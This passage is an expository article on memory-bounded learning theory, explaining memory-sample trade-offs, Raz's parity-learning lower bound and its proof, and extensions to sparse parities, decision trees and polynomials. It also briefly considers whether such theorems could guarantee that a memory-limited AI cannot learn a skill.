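# What memory limits can prove about what a learning system cannot learn

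## What does it mean for a learner to have limited memory?

Memory-bounded learning, a subject on the border between theoretical computer science and statistics, studies how much data a learner needs when it can carry only a limited number of bits from one sample to the next. Its main results are memory-sample trade-offs, theorems showing that a learner with less memory needs more samples. For some problems, halving the memory only doubles the data needed, but for others, a learner with too little memory would need more samples than anyone could collect.

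Unlike most claims that a computing task is out of reach, these theorems don't depend on unproven conjectures about how hard certain problems are. A memory-sample trade-off holds against every algorithm that fits in the memory, including ones nobody has thought of yet. This raises the question of whether such a theorem could guarantee that an AI system with restricted memory will never learn a particular dangerous skill. The answer depends on exactly what the theorems assume, starting with their model of the learner.

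### The streaming model

The model starts from a set of possible rules, called the concept class, each of which gives every input one of two labels. One rule is picked at random, and the learner has to identify it from a stream of samples. Each sample is a random input together with the label that the hidden rule gives it. When the next sample arrives, the learner has only what it stored from earlier ones. *Extractor-Based Time-Space Lower Bounds for Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2017) represents this problem as a table with a row for every input and a column for every rule. The hidden rule is a random column, and each sample shows the learner the entry in one random row of that column.

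The standard example is parity learning. The hidden rule and each input are strings of n bits. The ones in the hidden string mark positions in the input, and the label is "odd" or "even" depending on how many of those positions contain a one. If the hidden string is 1010, it marks the first and third positions. The input 1100 has a one in only the first of these, so its label is "odd".

A learner with S bits of working memory must fit everything it keeps from one sample to the next into those bits, including its current guess, stored samples, tallies and any record of its progress. The state after each sample is a function of the previous state and that sample, and the final answer is a function of the last state alone. The limit doesn't apply to computation within a step. Wu, Wang and Deng (2026), in *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation*, allow arbitrary computation during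 each update, and they don't count the program or a clock that tracks the number of samples as part of working memory. Garg and colleagues describe a learner with "infinite computational power".

This model gives the learner more resources than any real machine has, which makes its lower bounds stronger. If a learner with unlimited scratch space within each step cannot find the rule, then neither can any real machine with the same S bits between steps. Upper bounds in this model call for more caution, because the algorithm behind one may need an impractical amount of computation.

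It also matters that the data is random, because the many memory bounds that computer scientists have proved for streams arranged by an adversary mostly don't apply to random data. *Statistical Inference with Limited Memory* (Berg, Ordentlich and Shayevitz, 2023) gives the example of estimating how often two random entries of a list match. For an adversarial list, relative precision ε takes on the order of 1/ε² bits. For independent random draws from k possible values, the learner can compare each draw with the one before it and estimate how often they match, which takes on the order of log(k/ε) bits. The learning theorems concern random data, which is easier for the learner, so they are harder to prove and more significant.

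### Two simple learners

Four quantities recur throughout the subject. Each input is d bits long. Naming one rule in the concept class takes κ (kappa) bits, so the class has 2^κ rules. The stream has N samples, and the learner has S bits of working memory. In parity learning, d and κ both equal n, but in other problems they can differ greatly. For example, if each rule in the class copies one bit of a 1,024-bit input as the label, d is 1,024 but κ is only 10.

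The first learner stores every sample. A rule that disagrees with the hidden one on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits m random samples with probability at most (1−ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). There are fewer than 2^κ such rules, so the chance that any of them fits all m samples is below 2^κ·e^(−εm). This chance falls below one percent once m passes about (0.7κ + 4.6)/ε. For a fixed ε, a constant times κ samples is therefore enough to ensure, with probability above 99%, that any rule fitting them all is wrong on less than a fraction ε of inputs. Storing that many samples takes roughly d·κ bits. *Strong Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Natural Models* (Brown, Bun and Smith, 2022) points out that the same order of samples and memory suffices even when no rule fits the labels perfectly and the goal is only a rule close to the best one.

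In parity learning, two different hidden strings disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random sample has a one-half chance of ruling out a given wrong string. With n = 100, the chance that any wrong string still fits after 110 samples is less than one in a thousand. Storing those samples at 101 bits each takes 11,110 bits.

The second learner tries the rules one by one. It stores the number of the rule it is testing, which takes κ bits, and a small counter. It checks the rule against fresh samples, drops it at the first mistake, and stops when a rule gets enough samples right in a row. For parity with n = 100, a run of 110 correct labels gives the same one-in-a-thousand guarantee, and the counter needs 7 bits, so the learner needs 107 bits in total. But it drops a wrong string after two samples on average and tries about half of the 2^100 strings before it reaches the right one,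 so it needs around 10^30 samples, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion samples a second.

A simpler learner has the same weakness. Berg and colleagues describe it as waiting for rare events. It ignores every input except those containing exactly one 1, because the label of such an input is one bit of the hidden string. It needs little more than n bits of memory, but each of the n useful inputs appears on average once in 2^n samples.

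A learner that always ends with the exact rule needs at least κ bits, because its final memory state must distinguish 2^κ rules. The question is therefore where between κ and d·κ bits the memory requirement falls. On some problems, a better algorithm brings it most of the way down to κ. In the copy-one-bit problem with 1,024 positions, about 20 samples are enough, and storing them takes about 20,000 bits. A learner that instead keeps one mark per position, and crosses off each position that disagrees with a label, needs the same 20 samples but only 1,024 bits. Even trying the positions one at a time is practical, since testing 1,024 candidates at about two samples each takes only about 2,000 samples. Nobody found a comparable shortcut for parity, and a proof that none exists came only in 2016.

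### Branching programs

A proof that no learner can do something needs a description that covers all learners. *Fast Learning Requires Good Memory* (Raz, 2016), which proved that parity learning needs either memory quadratic in n or exponentially many samples, used branching programs for this. A branching program is a diagram of dots in columns. Each column stands for a moment in the stream, and each dot in it stands for a possible state of the learner's memory. Each dot has one arrow for each possible sample, leading to a dot in the next column. A stream of samples traces a path through the diagram, and the dot where the path ends gives the learner's answer. With N samples and S bits of memory, the diagram has N + 1 columns of at most 2^S dots each.

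For example, in parity with n = 1, the hidden string is a single bit x. Each input is a random bit, and its label is 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise. An input of 0 provides no information about x, because its label is always 0, while an input of 1 reveals x. A learner with three states, "no idea", "x is 0" and "x is 1", can start in "no idea", stay there while the inputs are 0, and move to the correct state at the first input of 1. It is wrong only if all N inputs are 0 and its final guess is wrong, which has probability ½·2^(−N).

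Merging "no idea" with "x is 0" leaves the learner with two states. It starts in the merged state and moves to "x is 1" only when it sees input 1 with label 1. Its error probability is exactly the same as with three states. With only one state, the learner is wrong half the time.

The only effect of a memory limit is to merge histories. Once two different histories lead to the same dot, the learner can never tell them apart again. For n = 1, some histories can be merged without losing anything the learner will need. For n = 100, every dot has 2^101 outgoing arrows, and proving a lower bound means showing that every way of directing them into 2^S dots loses something the learner will need.

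The arrows in the diagram can encode any computation, and their pattern may change from column to column, so the learner can keep track of time without using any of its memory. Tossing coins doesn't help the learner, because a learner that tosses coins is a mixture of learners that don't, and at least one of these does as well as the average. *Exponential quantum space advantage in random data streams* (Bouland, Ding and Jain, 2026), which uses branching programs to bound what ordinary computers can do in a comparison with quantum ones, therefore fixes all the random choices in advance.

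### Why forgetting costs so much more here

Branching programs are also the standard tool for studying time and memory in ordinary computation, but the bounds there are far weaker than the exponential ones for learning. In the best result Raz cites, for certain explicit functions of n bits, a program with somewhat less than n bits of memory needs time on the order of n·√(log n / log log n), which is barely more than it takes to read the input once. Ten years later, *XOR-Functions and Beyond in the Random Query Model* (Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy, 2026) still lists as open the problem of proving that time multiplied by memory must exceed n^(1+ε) for any explicit function with a one-bit answer.

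Raz's explanation is that in ordinary computation, the space that stores the input doesn't count as memory used. A program that computes a function of n bits can reread any of them at any time. A learner that doesn't store a sample can't look at it again, though it can always get another that is just as good on average.

The random-query model that Garg, Sundaresan and Velusamy study lies in between, and it shows how much time forgetting adds. The input is a fixed string of n bits. At each step the program receives a random position and the bit at that position, so a forgotten position reappears after n steps on average. Dinur's *Time-Space Lower Bounds for Bounded-Error Computation in the Random-Query Model* describes a program with almost no memory that computes whether the string has an odd number of ones. It waits for the first bit, then the second, and so on, which takes about n² steps.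 A program that stores the whole string needs only n bits of memory and about n·log n steps. Forgetting therefore multiplies the time by about n, and in the strongest bounds for this model, time multiplied by memory grows roughly as n². In parity learning there are 2^n possible inputs, so a learner that needs to see a particular one again waits 2^n steps on average. That wait is the source of the exponential time, and a learner that may reread its stream is a different case.

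### From two coins to the parity conjecture

Statisticians were the first to study limited memory, with Thomas Cover and Martin Hellman starting in the late 1960s after an earlier paper by Herbert Robbins on choosing between two slot machines. *Learning with Finite Memory* (Hellman and Cover, 1970) considers a learner with m memory states that must decide between two hypotheses from an endless stream of observations. The learner uses the same update rule at every step. The paper gives the exact lower limit on the learner's long-run error. When both hypotheses are equally likely initially, this limit is 1/(γ^((m−1)/2) + 1), where γ measures how strongly the most extreme observations distinguish the two hypotheses.

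Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 percent of the time. Then γ is 2.25 and the limit is 1/(1.5^(m−1) + 1). With two states, the error is 40 percent, which the learner gets by guessing that the coin favors whichever side came up last. Sixteen states, or four bits, lower it to about 0.2 percent, but it never reaches zero, however many tosses the learner sees.

All this assumes the learner has no clock. Cover showed that if the update rule may change with time, three states are enough to make the error arbitrarily small. Berg and colleagues consider such results absurd and count the clock as part of the learner's memory, which adds about log₂ N bits. Counting it matters a great deal when the whole memory is two bits, but hardly matters for parity, where the memory is on the scale of n² bits and even an exponentially long stream needs a clock of only about n bits.

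Researchers kept working on the topic for a few decades and then largely abandoned it. The limits they found arose because a learner with few states can't store a precise answer, which matters only when the data is exponentially larger than the memory. *Fundamental Limits of Online and Distributed Algorithms for Statistical Learning and Estimation* (Shamir, 2013) revived the topic with a problem where limited memory matters even though the answer is short. Each sample is a list of d random signs, all of them fair except one, which is plus with probability ½ + ρ, and the learner has to identify the biased position. Naming the position takes only log₂ d bits, and without a memory limit about log(d)/ρ² samples are enough to find it. A learner with b bits of memory needs on the order of (d/b)/ρ² samples, because it can track only some of the positions at a time and doesn't know which one to track.

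That is a linear trade-off, where halving the memory doubles the number of samples needed. In *Memory, Communication, and Statistical Queries*, Steinhardt, Valiant and Wager (2015) asked whether the trade-off could be much steeper for some concept class, making it easy to learn with enough memory but requiring more than polynomially many samples with too little. They proposed parity, and conjectured that any learner needs either n²/4 bits of memory or 2^(n/4) samples. They could prove a similar result only for learners whose memory always holds a set of linear equations. Raz noted that for learners in general, there was no non-trivial lower bound on samples for any learning problem, even with memory no larger than a single sample.

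The conjectured constants were too large. Raz observed that a learner with 2^(n/4) samples can discard all except those in which nearly the last quarter of the bits are zero. This leaves a parity problem about three quarters as long. A memory-efficient form of Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear equations, can solve it in about 9n²/64 bits, a little over half of n²/4. In March 2016, Steinhardt and colleagues restated the conjecture with an unspecified exponential in place of 2^(n/4). By then, Raz had proved a version with a smaller constant in front of n².

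### Three things called memory

In these theorems, S is the working memory used during learning. People also use "memory" for the size of the finished model and for the context a model holds while it runs. Parity with n = 100 shows the difference. A learner that stores everything uses 11,110 bits of working memory, while the rule it learns takes 100 bits. Applying that rule to an input read one bit at a time takes 1 bit for the running parity and 7 bits to track the position in the input.

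Learning can take more memory than storing the result, even in simple problems. Wu and colleagues studied how to estimate the average of noisy measurements in d dimensions. At a fixed accuracy, the answer can be written down in on the order of d bits, but a learner that uses the fewest possible samples needs on the order of d·log d bits while learning. Brown and colleagues found a much wider gap for some simple classifiers. They suggest that this may be one reason engineers often train a large neural network and then shrink it, since the larger network has room during training to keep information whose relevance only becomes clear later.

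For a language model, the finished model is the file of trained weights. Working memory during training is the current weights plus whatever else the training program carries from one batch of data to the next. The context is the text the model is currently handling, which it holds as a cache of intermediate results that grows with every word. A small weights file is therefore poor evidence that the learner was short of memory while it was learning. When a model with fixed weights learns a rule from examples in its prompt, the context serves as its working memory, and the model can look at the examples again as long as they stay in the context.

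## Why can a learner with too little memory not learn a parity?

In parity learning, the label b of a random n-bit input a is 1 if a has an odd number of ones in the positions that a hidden string x marks, and 0 otherwise. This means b = a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + aₙxₙ, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0, so each sample is a linear equation in the unknown bits of x. A learner with enough memory can solve these equations by Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time.

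### A three-bit parity by hand

Suppose the hidden string is 101 and the stream starts with these four samples:

- input 110, label 1, which means x₁ + x₂ = 1
- input 011, label 1, which means x₂ + x₃ = 1
- input 101, label 0, which means x₁ + x₃ = 0
- input 111, label 0, which means x₁ + x₂ + x₃ = 0

The first sample cuts the eight possible strings to four: 100, 101, 010 and 011. The learner adds the second equation to the first, which cancels x₂ and gives x₁ + x₃ = 0. It now holds x₁ + x₃ = 0 and x₂ + x₃ = 1, and only 010 and 101 satisfy both. The third sample repeats an equation the learner already has, so the learner discards it. Adding both stored equations to the fourth leaves x₃ = 1. The stored equations then give x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so the string is 101.

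A sample is useless only if its equation is a sum of equations the learner already has. If the learner has k independent equations, the chance of this is 2^(k−n), which is tiny until k is close to n. On average, the learner needs fewer than n + 2 samples to find all n unknowns.

Plain elimination stores up to n equations of n + 1 bits each, or about n² bits. Raz describes a version that needs less memory, and the example used it. After two useful samples, x₁ appeared only in the first equation and x₂ only in the second, so the learner had to store only the coefficient of x₃ and the label for each equation, four bits in all. In general, after k steps the learner stores n − k coefficients and a label for each of k equations. Memory use peaks halfway through, at about n²/4 bits. However, the learner can use a new equation only if the equation still contains the next unknown after the learner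 has removed the earlier ones. Half of all samples meet this condition, so this method takes about 2n samples.

### Raz's theorem

Raz's exact theorem, published on 5 February 2016, is that for any constant c below 1/20, there is a constant α above 0 such that a learner with at most c·n² bits of working memory and at most 2^(αn) samples finds the hidden string with probability at most O(2^(−αn)). The O means "up to a fixed factor", and the probability is over both the random hidden string and the random inputs. The paper's abstract gives the memory threshold as n²/25 bits. Raz also derived an encryption scheme from the theorem.

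Raz proves a stronger version, in which the learner may answer with a set of candidates instead of a single string. The set must consist of all solutions to at least 2n/5 independent linear equations, so for n = 1,000 it can contain as many as 2^600 strings. Below the memory threshold, the chance that the set contains the hidden string is still exponentially small, so the learner almost always fails to narrow the answer down even this far.

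With n = 1,000, the known methods and the theorem compare as follows.

| Learner | Working memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain elimination | about 1,000,000 bits | about 1,000 |
| Economical elimination | about 250,000 bits | about 2,000 |
| Any learner below Raz's threshold | under 40,000 bits | exponentially many |
| Trying every string | about 1,000 bits | about 2^1000 |

All of these memories are small by the standards of real computers. Economical elimination needs about 31 kilobytes, and the threshold in the abstract is 5 kilobytes. Elimination doesn't fit in a memory between those two sizes, and the 2016 theorem doesn't apply to it. A later proof by Raz raises the threshold to just under n²/12 bits, or about 10 kilobytes, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

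### Why the conjectured constants were too strong

Steinhardt and colleagues conjectured that, for n = 1,000, a learner needs either 250,000 bits of memory or 2^250 samples to learn a parity. Raz's counterexample is a learner that keeps only inputs ending in zeros, and it needs less memory and fewer samples than that.

Suppose the learner skips every sample unless the last 239 bits of the input are all 0. About one sample in 2^239 passes this test, so about 2,000 remain out of 2^250. In those samples the last 239 bits of the hidden string don't affect the label, so the learner only has to solve a parity problem on the first 761 bits. Economical elimination does this with about 1,500 samples and 145,000 bits of memory, far below the conjectured 250,000. The learner can then subtract the contribution of those 761 bits from later labels and find the other 239 by solving a much smaller parity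 problem.

The same trick works with any share of the bits. If the learner skips samples unless the last f·n bits are 0, it needs about 2^(fn) times as many samples, and its memory falls to about (1−f)²·n²/4. For n = 1,000, saving a tenth of the memory this way multiplies the number of samples by about 2^51. To get down to 40,000 bits, the learner has to wait for inputs that end in 600 zeros, which takes more than 2^600 samples. The minimum number of samples needed to learn a parity may therefore rise steeply as memory falls from about n²/4, although no proof covers the upper part of that memory range.

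### What a memory state reveals

The 2016 proof uses techniques specific to linear equations. Raz (2017), in *A Time-Space Lower Bound for a Large Class of Learning Problems*, gave a different proof that also covers many other concept classes. Garg and colleagues simplified it, and *Tight Time-Space Lower Bounds for Constant-Pass Learning* (Lyu, Tal and colleagues, 2023) recaps it before extending it to learners that reread their data. The proof fixes one memory state in which the learner would know a lot about x, and shows that a random stream almost never leads there.

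Each memory state v is a dot in the branching program. Many streams lead to v, and they are more likely under some hidden strings than under others, so Bayes' rule gives each string a probability, given that the learner is in v. This list of probabilities is the belief at v. At the start it is uniform, with 2^(−n) on every string. In the three-bit example, the belief after the first sample is 1/4 on each of the four remaining strings. When two histories merge into one state, the belief there is a weighted average of the beliefs for the separate histories.

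The best a learner in state v can do is output the most probable string. The proof measures how concentrated a belief is by, in effect, adding up the squares of its probabilities. This sum is the chance that two independent draws from the belief give the same string. It starts at 2^(−n) and doubles with each independent equation the learner stores.

The proof then sets a threshold for this sum at just under 2^(n/6) times its starting value, using the best choice of constants for parity. For n = 1,000, a learner that stores equations would reach this threshold with 167 of them. If the sum is below the threshold, no string has a probability above 2^(−5n/12), so the learner's answer is almost certainly wrong. A target is a state whose sum is above the threshold, and the learner has to reach one to have a better chance of success. The rest of the proof shows that learners with little memory almost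 never do.

### Why a target is so hard to reach

For a fixed target t, the overlap between the current belief and the belief at t is the chance that a string drawn from one equals a string drawn from the other. At the start, the overlap is 2^(−n) for every target. If the learner reaches t, the two beliefs are the same, so the overlap equals the sum of the squared probabilities in the belief at t, which is at least about 2^(n/6) times the starting value. With n = 1,000, the overlap must therefore double at least about 167 times by the time the learner reaches t.

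Each sample rules out the strings that are inconsistent with its label, and the remaining strings keep their relative weights. The new overlap is therefore the part of the old overlap that comes from the remaining strings, divided by the total probability of those strings under the current belief. If that part is half the old overlap and the total probability is one half, the overlap stays the same and the learner has made no progress towards t.

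A random input almost always halves both. Any input a divides the strings into those that would give it label 0 and those that would give it label 1. The imbalance of a is the difference in total probability between the two groups. For parity, the squared imbalances of all 2^n inputs add up to 2^n times the sum of squares of the belief. In the three-bit example after the first sample, this total is 8 × 1/4 = 2. It comes entirely from the inputs 000 and 110, whose labels the learner already knows, while the other six split the belief exactly in half.

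With n = 1,000 and a belief below the threshold, the squared imbalances add up to at most about 2^167, so at most about 2^267 of the 2^1000 inputs can have an imbalance above 2^(−50). The same calculation applies to the numerator of the ratio, where the weights are products of two beliefs. These products can be more concentrated, so the bound is weaker, but the fraction of inputs that split them unevenly is still only about 2^(−500).

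In the worst case, one of these rare inputs halves the bottom while the top keeps all its weight, which doubles the overlap. The learner needs about 167 such inputs to reach the target. Each has a chance of about 2^(−500), so the chance of getting them all is about 2^(−83,000). For general n, the number of rare inputs needed is a constant fraction of n and each has a chance of 2^(−Θ(n)), so the chance of reaching the target is 2^(−Θ(n²)), where Θ(n²) means n² up to constant factors. More samples give the rare inputs more places to occur, but N samples offer fewer than N^167 ways to place 167 of them. If N is 2^(αn) with a small α, these extra opportunities change only the constant in the exponent.

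This sketch follows a single history, but a learner with limited memory keeps merging histories. Raz therefore tracks the average, over all states in a column, of the overlap raised to the power k, where k is just under n/2 for parity. Merging two states averages their overlaps, and the k-th power of an average is never larger than the average of the k-th powers, so merging cannot increase this measure. A rare input can multiply the k-th power by 2^k, but such inputs make up less than a 2^(−k) share of the total. Each sample therefore raises the measure by only an exponentially small fraction, and it barely grows over the whole stream. States whose overlap is close to or below its starting value need separate treatment, but they contribute almost nothing. If the learner reached the target with probability p, the measure would be at least p·2^(nk/6) times its starting value. Since the measure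 barely grows, p is at most about 2^(−nk/6), which is close to 2^(−n²/12).

### Counting the states

So far, t has been one particular target. A learner with S bits has at most 2^S states in each column, and all of them could be targets, so there are at most about N·2^S targets. The learner reaches each with a chance of about 2^(−n²/12) or less. By the union bound, the chance that it reaches at least one target is at most the sum of these chances. If S is a constant factor below n²/12 and N is not too large an exponential, the chance of reaching any target is exponentially small.

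Raz notes that the limit on memory enters the proof only here. The rest of the argument holds for any learner, including one that does elimination with a million bits. That learner also has almost no chance of reaching any given well-informed state, because such a state corresponds to particular equations and the inputs are random. It succeeds because it has so many well-informed states that it is practically certain to reach one. Limiting the memory reduces the number of these states enough to make the total probability of reaching any of them negligible.

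The argument also assumed that beliefs stay spread out and that the ratio's denominator always splits evenly. To guarantee this, the proof stops following the learner as soon as any of three things happens, and counts that as a success for the learner.

- **The next input splits the current belief unevenly.** If the surviving strings held only one percent of the belief, the overlap could grow a hundredfold in one step. The chance of such an input is exponentially small in n, but this is far too large to multiply by 2^S targets. Fortunately, whether an input splits the current belief evenly has nothing to do with the target, so the proof adds up this chance over the N samples only.
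- **The learner reaches a target.** This stop ensures that every belief before it is spread out.
- **The true hidden string already has an unusually high probability.** This can happen even if the belief as a whole is spread out. The stop puts a ceiling on the individual probabilities in the current belief, which the proof needs in order to control the products at the top of the ratio.

For a small enough α, the total chance that the proof stops within 2^(αn) samples is exponentially small. If it doesn't stop, the learner ends in a state below the threshold, where its answer is almost certainly wrong.

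Garg and colleagues extended this result to learners that only have to predict labels, not name the hidden string. Under the same limits, a learner has at most an O(2^(−r/4)) chance of ending up with a rule that is right on more than ½ + 2^(−r/4) of all inputs, where r grows in proportion to n for parity. A learner with too little memory therefore predicts parities about as well as a coin toss would.

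### The original proof

Raz's 2016 proof starts with learners whose every memory state carries a list of linear equations that x is certain to satisfy. The strings that satisfy such a list form an affine subspace. For n = 1,000, a given sequence of 200 samples has a chance of at most about 2^(−140,000) of taking such a learner to one particular state with 200 independent equations, because each of those inputs has to fall into a set containing at most one in 2^600 of all inputs. The proof then converts an arbitrary learner into one of this kind, which is harder. The belief at any state is close to a mixture of uniform distributions over affine subspaces. Raz groups these subspaces so that a larger subspace represents each group well, and splits the state into one new state per group. This multiplies the number of states by about 2^90,000. Subtracting 90,000 from 140,000 leaves 50,000 bits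 to cover the learner's own memory and the many places in the stream where the 200 samples could fall. For general n the remainder is about n²/20, which is why c must be below 1/20.

### How many samples does the theorem guarantee?

The theorem states only that some α above 0 exists for each c, so by itself it guarantees nothing about any particular n. If α were one in a million, then for n = 1,000 the limit of 2^(αn) samples would be less than two, and any learner could exceed it.

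The end of Raz's proof shows that, for large enough n, any α below (5/3)·(1/20 − c) works. At the abstract's threshold of c = 1/25, that means any α below 1/60. For n = 1,000, the bound can be calculated directly. The proof has 50,000 bits to spare, and a memory of 40,000 bits leaves slightly under 10,000. Each doubling of the number of samples uses about 600 bits, so the remainder is enough for 16 doublings. A learner with 40,000 bits of memory and 65,536 samples therefore finds a random 1,000-bit string with a probability below one in 10,000, and this guarantee has no unknown constants.

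The proved lower bound grows exponentially with n, but at the memory threshold for n = 1,000 it is only 65,536 samples. That is about 8 megabytes of data, which an ordinary computer could process in a moment. The skipping method needs more than 2^600 samples with the same memory. The true requirement could lie anywhere between these two figures, and a safety guarantee can rely only on the lower one.

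The same proof gives a useful guarantee if the memory is well below the threshold or the hidden string is longer. For n = 1,000, reducing the memory from 40,000 bits to 10,000 raises the bound to 2^66 samples, which would take more than 2,000 years at a billion samples a second. For n = 10,000 and a memory of n²/25, or 4 million bits, the bound is 2^166 samples. If a learner has a gigabyte of working memory, a hidden string of 415,000 bits is long enough to guarantee that even after 2^85 samples, the learner fails except with negligible probability.

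The later proofs allow more memory, but their constants are harder to determine. Raz's 2017 theorem covers any c below 1/12, but it requires a "sufficiently small" constant in the sample bound and a sufficiently large n, and gives no value for either. Garg and colleagues give a formula that links memory to samples. For parity with n = 1,000 and 40,000 bits of memory, it yields tens of millions of samples instead of 65,536. But their theorem also holds only when its parameters exceed an unspecified constant, which someone would have to work out from the proof before using the theorem for a concrete guarantee.

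The guarantee is also an average over all hidden strings, so it doesn't protect any particular one. A learner whose program already contains a string can output it without reading any samples, and it will be right whenever that string is the hidden one. This is consistent with the theorem, because such a guess succeeds with probability only 2^(−n) when the hidden string is drawn at random. A guarantee based on the theorem therefore requires that the hidden string was random and that the learner had no information about it before the stream began.

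## Which other rules are this hard to learn with little memory?

Raz's 2017 proof uses only the fact that, for parities, almost every input splits the learner's belief evenly between the two possible labels while that belief is spread over many strings. Any class of rules with this property is hard to learn with little memory for the same reason. Garg and colleagues expressed the property as a condition on the table with a row for every input and a column for every rule.

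### A table with no lopsided blocks

Each entry in the table is +1 for one label and −1 for the other. A block consists of the entries where any chosen set of rows meets any chosen set of columns, and neither the rows nor the columns have to be adjacent. Its bias is the absolute value of the average of its entries. The bias is 0 if the block has as many +1s as −1s, and 1 if all its entries are the same.

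The condition requires every block with at least a 2^(−k) share of the rows and at least a 2^(−ℓ) share of the columns to have a bias of at most 2^(−r). If the table satisfies the condition, a learner needs Ω(k·ℓ) bits of memory or 2^(Ω(r)) samples, where Ω means "at least a fixed fraction of". With less of both, its chance of identifying the hidden rule is at most 2^(−Ω(r)).

The columns of a block are the rules that a learner still considers possible, and the rows are inputs it may see next. Suppose the learner has narrowed the rules down to a 2^(−ℓ) share. If it could predict the labels of many inputs noticeably better than chance, the same label would be noticeably more likely for at least half of those inputs. That half and the remaining rules would form a lopsided block, which the condition forbids. So the learner can predict at most about a 2^(−k) share of inputs this well. The counting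 argument for parity then applies. To reach any particular well-informed state, the learner must see on the order of ℓ of these rare inputs. This happens with probability around 2^(−kℓ), so the learner needs about k·ℓ bits of memory.

### Parities pass and thresholds fail

For parity with n = 2, the table looks like this, with + for an even label and − for an odd one.

| Input | String 00 | String 01 | String 10 | String 11 |
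|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | + | + | + | + |
| 01 | + | − | + | − |
| 10 | + | + | − | − |
| 11 | + | − | − | + |

For every n, any two rows agree in exactly half of the columns. Lindsey's lemma then implies that the entries of a block with A rows and B columns add up to at most √(A·B·2^n), so the block's bias is at most √(2^n/(A·B)). If A and B are both at least 2^(3n/4), the bias is at most 2^(−n/4). Parity therefore satisfies the condition with k, ℓ and r all equal to n/4, and by the theorem, learning it requires Ω(n²) bits of memory or 2^(Ω(n)) samples.

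Small blocks can still have the same sign in every entry. In the table above, inputs 00 and 10 with strings 00 and 01 form a block of four plus signs. The theorem still holds because a learner needs a lot of information to narrow its remaining candidates to those in such a block.

Garg and colleagues get better constants by measuring balance against beliefs instead of blocks. They ask what share of inputs can split a belief unevenly if the sum of its squared probabilities is at most 2^(2ℓ) times its starting value. Their memory bound is c·k·ℓ for any c below 2/3, and parity qualifies whenever k + 2ℓ + 2r is at most n. Taking k close to n/2 and ℓ close to n/4 gives n²/12, the threshold in Raz's 2017 theorem.

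*Towards a combinatorial characterization of bounded memory learning* (Gonen, Lovett and Moshkovitz, 2020) contrasts parities with thresholds, an easy class. Suppose each input is a 64-bit number, labeled plus if it is at least as large as a hidden threshold. The inputs in the upper half of the range and the thresholds in the lower half form a block that covers a quarter of the table. Every entry in this block is plus, so the condition fails badly.

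A learner for thresholds needs to store only two numbers, the largest labelled minus so far and the smallest labelled plus, which take 128 bits in total. After 1,000 samples, only about 0.2 percent of all inputs lie between those two numbers on average, so any threshold between them labels almost all inputs correctly. Storing all 1,000 samples would take 65,000 bits.

Most concept classes are like parity, and unlike thresholds, in being hard to learn with little memory. If each entry in the table is set by a coin toss, and the numbers of rows and columns aren't too unequal, the condition almost certainly holds with k equal to half the bits needed to name an input and ℓ equal to half the bits needed to name a rule. Moshkovitz and Moshkovitz had already concluded in *Mixing Implies Lower Bounds for Space Bounded Learning* (2017) that almost all classes are unlearnable below a certain amount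 of memory. They point out that simple counting cannot prove this, because there are far more possible learners than concept classes. But the rules people want a machine to learn usually have some structure for a learner to exploit, which coin-toss rules lack.

### When only a few bits matter

A sparse parity is a parity whose hidden string contains only w ones, so only w of the n input bits affect the label. The learner knows w but not the positions. Kol, Raz and Tal (2016), in *Time-Space Hardness of Learning Sparse Parities*, proved two lower bounds for this problem:

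- For w up to n/2, a learner needs Ω(n·w) bits of memory or 2^(Ω(w)) samples.
- For w up to n^0.9, a learner needs Ω(n·w^0.99) bits of memory or w^(Ω(w)) samples.

The memory requirement grows with the length of the input, but the sample requirement depends only on the number of relevant bits, w. When w = 3, w^w is 27, and the unknown constant in the exponent makes the bound smaller still. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a learner that finds a three-bit parity with very little memory, however long the input is.

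One such learner tries every choice of three positions, one at a time, which is about 166 million choices when n = 1,000. Kol and colleagues also describe a compromise between this and storing everything. The learner guesses a set of positions that may contain all the relevant ones, stores only those bits of each sample, and looks for a parity within the set that fits. If there is none, it guesses another set. A set of 100 positions contains all three relevant ones about once in 1,000 guesses. The guesses can follow a fixed schedule, so they take up no memory.

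| Learner for w = 3, n = 1,000 | Working memory | Samples |
|---|---|---|
| Storing whole samples | about 38,000 bits | 38 |
| Guessing 100 positions at a time | about 3,000 bits | about 30,000 |
| Trying every triple | 34 bits | about 170 million |

Even the last learner needs only about 21 gigabytes of data. Limiting memory slows it down, but doesn't stop it.

Kol and colleagues call a class time-space hard if every learner needs either memory that grows faster than the length of a sample or more than polynomially many samples. Sparse parities are time-space hard when w grows faster than log n / log log n. Below that threshold, the guessing learner succeeds with polynomially many samples and less memory than a single sample takes up, so the threshold cannot be lowered.

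### Decision trees and formulas

Hardness carries over from a class to any larger class that contains it, because a learner for the larger class also has to handle the rules in the smaller one. Kol and colleagues used this to cover three standard classes:

- **Juntas** are rules that depend on only a few of the input bits. A parity of w bits is a junta of size w.
- **Decision trees** ask about one input bit at a time, with each question depending on earlier answers, and end in a label. A parity of w bits needs a tree with 2^w endings.
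- **DNF formulas** are lists of conditions, each requiring certain bits to have certain values. The label is "yes" if at least one condition holds. A parity of w bits can be written with 2^(w−1) conditions, one for each odd pattern.

For n = 1,024 and w = 10, the tree has 1,024 endings and the formula has 512 conditions. So juntas of logarithmic size, and trees and formulas of size proportional to n, are time-space hard to learn.

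However, Moshkovitz and Moshkovitz, in *Mixing Implies Strong Lower Bounds for Space Bounded Learning* (2017), call these bounds weak when w is around log n. For n = 1,024 and w = 10, the memory bound is at most a constant times the size of ten samples, and the sample bound is 10^10 raised to an unknown constant power. The argument also concerns only the parities inside each class, so a learner could fail on those and still learn most small decision trees that occur in practice.

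### Polynomials and three measures of balance

A polynomial rule adds up products of input bits, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Its degree is the largest number of bits multiplied together, so a parity has degree one. A quadratic rule on m input bits may include any of m(m+1)/2 terms, and specifying the rule takes one bit per term. For 100-bit inputs, that is 5,050 bits. A learner can find which terms the rule includes by solving linear equations, with one unknown per term. This takes somewhat more than 5,000 samples, or about half a million bits of data.

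Beame, Oveis Gharan and Yang (2017), in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces*, proved that learning quadratic rules requires either this order of memory, m times the number of terms, or 2^(Ω(m)) samples. The memory requirement grows as m³, although each sample takes only m + 1 bits.

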